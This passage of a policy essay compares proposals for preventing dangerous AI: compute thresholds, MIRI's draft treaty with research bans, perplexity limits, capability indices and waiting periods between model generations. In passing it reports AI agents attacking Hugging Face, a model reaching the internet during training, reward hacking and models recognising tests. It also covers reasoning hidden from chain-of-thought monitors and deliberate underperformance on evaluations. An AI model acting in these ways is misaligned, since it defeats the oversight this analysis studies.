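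This is about 1/500 of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Carlsmith's plausible range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A similar calculation in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives 10^23 to 10^25.

The next table shows how long various clusters would take to perform that many operations if the chips ran at a quarter of peak speed and the work divided perfectly among them.

| One lifetime of computation | 8 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 700,000 H100s (about New Carlisle's size) |
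|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (low) | 2 months | 11 hours | 1 minute |
| 10^24 FLOP (middle) | 16 years | 7 weeks | 1.6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (high) | 1,600 years | 13 years | 1 week |

At the middle estimate, training a system in a reasonable time would take hundreds or thousands of chips, even with a method as efficient as the brain. That is far fewer than a frontier lab has, but inspectors could still hope to find a cluster of that size. A handful of chips would be enough only near the bottom of the range, where Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 falls. Byrnes argues for a low figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a well-designed system would need.

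### The cost of finding the method

The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but not how hard it would be to find one. Carlsmith stresses that the right software "may be very hard to create". Byrnes himself says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, without success. Neither point shows how much of the search would need large computers.

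A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so 30 years of experience may be more like fine-tuning than training from scratch. *Without a trajectory change the development of AGI is likely* counts both the evolutionary past and a person's own experience as training data, though of very different kinds. If developers had to replicate what evolution did, the estimate of 10^24 FLOP would be much too low.

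Byrnes's points about the small genome and the uniform cortex answer part of this well. The genome can't hold much detailed knowledge, so people must learn most of what they know after birth. But a short set of instructions can take an enormous search to find, so we can't infer much from the genome's size about how many designs evolution had to try. Developers might avoid most of that search by studying the finished brain, as Byrnes expects, or by using what they have already learned from neural networks.

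Some estimates for training a brain-sized system with ordinary machine learning are far higher. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, arrived at roughly 10^33 FLOP, according to a summary of the debate in *Moore's Law*. That is about two million times the largest known training run. Her estimate now looks too pessimistic about machine learning, since models trained with far less can already do a good deal of AI research. The same summary reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence might need very little hardware. He thinks inferring AI's computing needs from the brain's is as much of a mistake as concluding that a human-level AI must use 20 watts because a brain uses about that much.

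A chip is limited by how fast it can fetch numbers from memory as well as by how many operations it can perform, whereas brains keep memory and computation in the same place. A commenter on Byrnes's post about hardware calculated that a model with as many connections as the brain would need about 100 high-end gaming cards, because one card couldn't read its memory fast enough. Byrnes doubts that a model would have to store so much. Even if the commenter is right, 100 gaming cards are a small cluster by industry standards.

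The estimate of 10^24 FLOP is for one person, who is not superintelligent. Byrnes thinks that developers could get from there to superintelligence by giving the system more neurons, running it faster and making many copies that share what they learn, all of which takes compute. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, running one copy at human speed would take all of an H100's capacity, so a million copies would need more chips than New Carlisle has. Training with little compute would therefore not remove every need for large clusters. But the world already has millions of AI chips for ordinary purposes, and a capable system might rent or hijack them.

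### Limits on small clusters

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They accept that AI's need for huge amounts of compute is temporary, and conclude that a ban has to cover even very small clusters. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's website, suggests making it illegal for anyone to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring.

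They don't claim to know that nine H100s would be dangerous. They see no point in trying to find the highest safe number, because if the limit is too low, some people have to give up interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone dies. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000 in 2025, more than most hobbyists can afford. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same site, is a little looser. Monitoring would start above 16 H100-equivalents, and an international agency could change the number.

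These limits leave an enormous margin against present methods but might leave none against a brain-like method. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is also the middle estimate for the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. Eight H100s would need 16 years to do that much, but they could complete Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about four months. A lower limit would soon cover consumer hardware. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people could train powerful AI on widely available machines, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would become onerous and would fail sooner.

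This is why they also want to ban research into more efficient algorithms. Closing the large data centres would not be enough, because people could still find better methods by studying existing language models. The limit on chips would delay superintelligence only for as long as the research ban prevented the discovery of a much better method.

### Whether FLOP is a good measure of danger

Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds would apply even if nobody discovered another efficient method. She argues that the amount of FLOP used to train a model doesn't reliably indicate how risky it is. Governments never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the point where models need more scrutiny, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Some harms, such as leaking private information from the training data, already occur in models far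 below those thresholds.

Hooker also notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, and that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. She credits better data and training techniques. These comparisons are a little less damaging to FLOP thresholds than they seem, because they count only parameters, and training a small model on far more text can take as many FLOP as training a large one. Her harder argument to answer is that a model may become much more capable when it has longer to work on a problem, and a limit on training compute doesn't count the compute used for inference.

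Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and says regulators shouldn't use it to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler see it as one tool among several, to use alongside tests of what models can do. A rough measure is good enough for a regulator deciding which models to look at first, since further tests can correct the mistakes.

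A compute threshold works less well as the basis of a ban, because the threshold itself then decides what people may build. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept a limit that stops many harmless projects, but the ban fails if the limit misses a dangerous one. Hooker's own proposal wouldn't solve this. She would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. That would help a regulator keep up with a growing industry, but the threshold would rise whenever developers trained bigger models, and a ban needs one that falls as methods improve.

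## The case for a treaty now, with limits on research as well as chips

Limits on chips would work for longer if AI methods improved more slowly, so the most detailed plan for preventing superintelligence restricts research too. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote it as a complete treaty text of fifteen articles, with commentary, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think that frontier AI still takes thousands of expensive chips, so governments could still stop its development, but they expect this to get harder every year. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett, one of the four, expands on this concern and describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

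The authors believe that developers are not on track to align superintelligence in time. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and they want it to last until researchers have solved alignment, which could take decades. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will object that such a long halt gives up too much, even if the plan works well.

### The limits on training and chips

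The draft counts all the FLOP in a training run, including reinforcement learning and other later stages. Its main rules are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
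| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared, monitored site |

Even in 2025, the limit of 10^24 FLOP was below the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek had used for V3. Scher and colleagues point out that countries have agreed to limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous.

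For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Officials could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

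Older models have a separate rule because a treaty can't undo the release of a model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but they could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay in place, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Companies could continue to run existing models as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't being used for forbidden training. Otherwise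 the chips would have to stay off. The technology for checking this is still immature.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would handle the details, subject to a veto by either country. Its director could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The veto would prevent one country from loosening the rules alone, but it would also let either country block a lower threshold when better methods made one necessary.

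In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a new international agency that would do the monitoring. The November draft relies more on American and Chinese intelligence services, because the authors expect each country to insist on checking for itself.

If any country tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined the agreement, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large clusters first. The paper acknowledges that such provisions can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

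### How long 16 chips would take

Scher and colleagues chose the limit on unmonitored chips to fit the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI training. The authors assume that someone uses 8-bit numbers and keeps the chips working at half their peak speed:

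16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Matching Grok 4's training run would take them about a thousand years. These assumptions favor a cheater. With 16-bit numbers and chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take eight years.

A small hidden cluster could not easily break the main limit, but it could break the limit on further training of older models, because it would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft treaty prohibits such training, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. Since fine-tuning takes so little compute, 10^23 FLOP could change a published model a great deal.

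Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university lab might have. Scher's talk put the limit at eight chips. The later draft sets it at 16, partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, but allows for a return to eight.

A group could also spread one training run across many small clusters connected over the internet. The draft therefore treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into this kind of training. Barnett considers such training one of the main ways to produce a dangerous model without large sites. Companies and smaller groups are still publishing better techniques for it.

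### Why the draft also restricts research

The calculation for 16 chips gives the amount of computing they can do, but better methods would let the same amount achieve more. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60.

At the threefold rate, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after a year to keep the same protection. After two and a half years, the limit would be a single chip. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would reach one chip in about 19 months. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They present the restrictions on research as a way to avoid it.

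Progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 estimate, the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. After another such discovery, 16 chips could do in a little over three months what had previously taken them two years. Governments could foresee steady progress and adjust the limits, but they might have no warning of a jump.

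The authors still worry that someone will get a method other than deep learning to work. They think such a method would probably need far less compute, and that their limits on chips would not stop it. As evidence that much more efficient methods exist, they note that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Their reasoning is close to Byrnes's, but they don't share his confidence that language models will never become superintelligent.

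The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into improving AI chips and how they are made, partly because a data centre with efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Officials would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

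An earlier draft of the treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was broader. Its Article VIII covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or efficient, and all AI research outside machine learning. The November text covers only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. This spares more harmless research, but it may also allow much of the steady progress the treaty is meant to stop, because a threefold gain in a year can come from dozens of small improvements, none of them dramatic. Officials could change the limits, and companies and scientists would probably press constantly for looser ones.

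### A compute cap without a research ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years earlier. The two drafts differ more in how they would keep the limit effective.

| | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight starts at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
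| Response to better methods | Review of the limit at least once a year | Changes to the limit, plus restrictions on research |
| Large clusters | Countries report their own | Countries move them to monitored sites or declare them, and inspectors check |
| Who enforces it | An agency that countries would negotiate later | A technical body, with the United States and China checking independently |
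| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months |

Miotti and Wasil knew dangerous AI would need less compute over time, and they relied on the annual review to deal with this. Their treaty would be simpler to negotiate and would leave scientists free to publish. But the limit would have to keep falling, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

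Methods had improved between the two drafts, so the later limit was looser than it looked. At the rate of threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 used nine times as much effective compute as a run of the same size in late 2023. By late 2026 the factor was 27. To match the protection Miotti and Wasil intended, a treaty signed today would need a limit below 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in a month.

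*Taking control* (2023) proposed that the United States and Britain cap training at home immediately. It also proposed that most of the major AI powers sign such a treaty within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but none followed.

### The argument against waiting

Some people would rather wait for clearer signs of danger before accepting a halt. In his talk, Scher compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody knows how capable the next model will be until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to undo the damage.

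The main reason for a treaty now is that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. Deleting the model might not help, because a country could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. The largest published models take up only about a terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many chips.

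Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help people build a dangerous successor. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously meet that standard, so their draft agreement lets people keep using them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026 and repeated that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it "today". Barnett's August 2026 paper still treats existing models as safe to run.

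Claude's large role in Anthropic's research makes that judgement harder to defend. People still supervise the work, and speeding up research is not the same as automating it. But if current models already help enough to count as dangerous, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as whether anyone is training new ones. That would make the agreement somewhat less appealing, since it is meant to leave today's AI largely alone.

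Waiting also lets chips spread to more countries, and a government that expects a ban has a reason to build up a hidden stock before the ban starts. Barnett separates changes that governments could reverse, such as a country's refusal to allow inspections, from those they couldn't, such as an algorithm becoming widely known.

There may be no clear sign that the last chance to act has come, so Barnett recommends taking less drastic steps now. Governments could track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They could also require developers to report what their models can do. A government could do all this without deciding whether to support a ban.

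The case for an immediate halt is harder to make, because uncertainty alone would have justified one at almost any time. Since 2023, developers have trained models with hundreds of times the compute allowed by the treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed that year, and none has caused a global catastrophe. This doesn't show that the next generation will be safe, but it does show that a cautious limit can block useful models that would not have caused a catastrophe.

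Scher and colleagues say their plan may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. They see an early sign of change in models that improve by working longer on each answer. They also considered a stricter plan, in which countries would destroy their AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. In any case, closing the factories would do little against a method that needs few chips.

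### Objections to a ban on research

The authors accept that a ban would sacrifice real benefits. Specialised systems could continue to improve, and the limit would still allow another system like AlphaFold 2. But medicine and science would lose whatever more capable general-purpose models might have contributed. The costs to business would also be much larger than in most earlier agreements. Scher notes that the market for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion. Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market's size with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large.

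A ban could also slow work on alignment. Some researchers hope that more capable AI will help solve alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly and people might not be able to trust their answers. But much alignment research involves training models, and a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Officials would have to decide which of this work to allow, and cautious ones might block some of the research that the halt is supposed to give people time for.

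Other critics reject arms control for AI altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the premise that the United States and China are investing so much in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. Scher answers that a country gains no advantage from a superintelligence it cannot control, because the system would destroy that country along with everyone else. This will persuade only people who already think that control would probably fail, since a government that expects to control superintelligence has good reason to want it first.

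In the United States, a ban on research could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovers it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. People often cite a later case about encryption software as showing that code is protected speech, but Scher notes that it also left no strongly binding precedent. He concludes that the law is still unclear.

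Scher cites the old controls on encryption as a precedent for governments restricting research. Sastry and colleagues cite the government's failure to contain RSA as evidence that algorithms are hard to control. Both can be right, since a government can have the legal power to suppress an idea and still fail to stop it from spreading. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as in 1975, when biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Such agreements are harder to reach when companies expect enormous profits from the research.

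The monitoring could also make governments too powerful. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that states already regulate a great deal, and that banning one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse, because if someone did manage to control a superintelligence, as few as one to ten people might gain unrivalled power. The danger from the treaty depends on how far the monitoring spreads. Inspecting large data centres would affect few people directly, but checking what scientists work on would be more intrusive, even if there were few of them.

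Scher and colleagues think the group of people able to contribute to the restricted research would be small enough to monitor. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They put the number who could contribute to the restricted research at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would interview these people, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues also suggest helping researchers find other jobs, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

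In his talk, Scher calls this a "kitchen sink approach" and one of the weak points of the plan. It would probably work best against large companies, since hundreds of well-known researchers can't easily disappear into a secret project. A few people using ordinary computers to look for an alternative to deep learning would be much harder to catch, according to the draft's commentary. Limits on chips would also do the least to stop their research.

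Restrictions on people would matter less if AI did most of the research. Anthropic's internal platform has 30,000 agents, six times the number of technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for all the leading companies combined. Running that many agents requires large data centres, where inspectors could at least demand to see what the agents were working on. But if someone published an equally capable model, a small group could use it for research on a cluster that the agreement leaves unmonitored.

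## The case for limiting capability and pace instead of compute

Treaties and laws that count FLOP rely on training compute as a fair guide to what a model can do. In 2026, senior people at the leading American labs began to argue publicly that it isn't a good enough guide. They would rather limit how capable models become, or how quickly one model helps build the next. They want to slow AI development without banning superintelligence, so their proposals would burden companies much less than MIRI's draft treaty would.

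### The thresholds in law

Existing laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must publish a report on each frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how large a model a company can train.

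These thresholds can miss some of the world's most capable models. Some of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan disclosed as taking less than 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, yet they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The state's legislators partly foresaw this, writing in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

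Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, published the same figure on 4 December 2026. He argues that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his complaint that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, this tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

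The disclosure also worried people who favour international limits on compute. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But 10^26 FLOP would take 25,000 H100s about six months at a quarter of their peak speed, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for a family of mid-sized Claude models, and now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. If a close observer's estimate can be more than three times too high, regulators will need the developers' own records to apply any threshold.

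### A shared limit on perplexity

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. He wants labs to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test text, let p be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, on OpenAI's internal code. The typical probability in the table is e^−loss, a geometric average of p.

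| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Transformative, but unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to agree on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. One possible condition is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Once developers had met the condition, they could move to a higher limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind on 30 November. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo*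 (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman specified no number, deadline, referee or role for government.

Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity does not loosen as pretraining methods improve. A developer that can reach the limit with a tenth of the chips still has to stop there, whether people or AI systems found the better method. The developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, so it could stop a run before crossing the limit.

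But nobody knows where to put the limit, because nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which loss. A first limit of 0.70 would be a guess, as limits on FLOP are. Loss also has an unknown floor above zero, because text is never fully predictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Developers would then have to set successive limits closer together.

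Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. thezvi notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more useful. Nearly all of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Pretraining began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

### Why Kaplan rejects a limit on loss alone

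Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He agreed that labs should share such data, but objected to using loss as the only limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

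| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

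Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change how labs train their models, possibly for the worse. Labs could comply by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning. If the tasks in that training have flaws, a model can learn to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want. IT之家 reports figures that fit this concern. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the larger model may only look better behaved.

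Kaplan accepts that larger pretrained models bring a different danger, because they can do more of their reasoning internally, where a chain-of-thought monitor cannot read it. Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, is also better than earlier ones at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan thinks labs can keep catching specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they make the monitors more capable as the models grow. Pachocki expects labs' alignment tests to become less reliable as loss falls. So the two disagree partly about which stage of training is harder to make safe, and there is too little evidence so far to settle the question.

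### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve a great deal at a fixed loss, but he chose them to make that point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the general trend in models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model underneath, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and fitted a simple equation:

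ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The number of points models gain in a year when the loss stays the same, c, came out at 6.9. That is 52% (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained over the same period. If the same held for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

The rate of 6.9 points a year may not hold under a limit, because Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining as well. Under a limit, the same companies would probably move the money and researchers they now spend on pretraining into the later stages, and models might then improve faster. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, in about a year, with almost no change in loss. That is more than the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier as a whole,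 although Anthropic's scores and Epoch AI's may not be on the same scale. But this was when OpenAI first taught its models to reason at length, and a gain like that may not come again.

Halving the speed of progress would still help someone who wants more time for safety research. For a ban on superintelligence, it would only delay the problem, unless abilities at a fixed loss eventually stop improving. Ivanov's data cover 18 months and show no sign of where that improvement would stop.

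Kaplan proposes that labs test finished models with an index such as ECI, check whether the models can get past safety monitors, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would count gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. But companies, which now try to score as high as they can, would have reason to score lower under a limit, perhaps by testing a model with poor instructions or too little time to think. Evaluators would have to work hard to find out what the model can do. As with any limit on abilities, a developer might learn only after training that its model exceeds it.

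### A wait between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei opposes stopping development. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can build it safely.

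The first part would apply well before a company releases anything. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A law that covered only released models would not cover incidents during training, such as a recent one at OpenAI. On 20 September, one of the company's internal models connected to the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters, Infobae reports. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and did not resume training for 11 days.

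Amodei's speed limit would require a lab that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The rule does little at today's speeds and much more if AI research becomes very fast. If a lab takes six months to build each generation and a 90-day wait simply adds to that time, the lab produces new generations a third more slowly. If AI cut the six months to one, the same wait would slow the lab by three quarters. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year if each one depended on the last.

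The waiting rule has three weaknesses. A lab could keep doing research with its older models during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter than these figures suggest. The rule also doesn't limit how much capability can increase with each generation, and four very large increases could be more dangerous than a dozen small ones. Finally, a regulator would need to decide whether a new model is enough of an advance for the rule to apply, which brings back the problem of measuring capability.

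Anthropic has voluntarily made a related delay. It postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards, and says it will wait longer if the work is not ready. Its smaller experiments continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI says its own pause in September made it less competitive, which is a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone over delays by individual companies. A private agreement between companies might also be illegal. Six days after the heads of four AI companies called for a slowdown in September, four paying subscribers sued the companies for allegedly agreeing to hold back their products.

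### Moving chips to other work

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes intervening only if automated AI research becomes dangerous. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new applications, or making further automation safer.

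This plan would be easier on the companies than a halt, because they could keep earning money from their chips. It would also let the public use existing AI more widely. But a company can quickly move chips from serving customers back to research, so a government would have to keep watching after the company had complied. The incentives would also have to be worth more than the lead the company gave up.

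Someone also has to decide what counts as research that makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define it for laws or commitments that would limit the compute spent on it. Their simplest option is to count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and product development, so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and people outside the companies can still use the models. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work than let a company disguise capability research as something else. They exclude activities that use little compute, which makes the rule easier to apply but would miss a valuable idea that took few experiments to find.

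Something similar may become law in California. An expert panel has recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would also let the state cap that amount. Such a cap would again limit compute, but based on what the chips are used for rather than the size of a single training run. It would cover the experiments that go into a new model, which training thresholds leave out.

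### What outsiders would have to see

An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the models that run on them. All the alternatives require more access to a lab's work.

| What the rule limits | What an outsider must examine | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buildings, sales records and the chips themselves | Hide a cluster |
| Training FLOP | Records of what the chips did | Leave part of a run out of the records |
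| Perplexity | The pretrained model and a secret test text | Make the model predict text badly on purpose |
| ECI | The finished model and the way the lab tests it | Hold back the model's performance |
| Use of a new model in research | Activity on the lab's internal systems | Use the model secretly during the wait |
| Compute for AI research | The purpose of each large job | Describe the research as something else |

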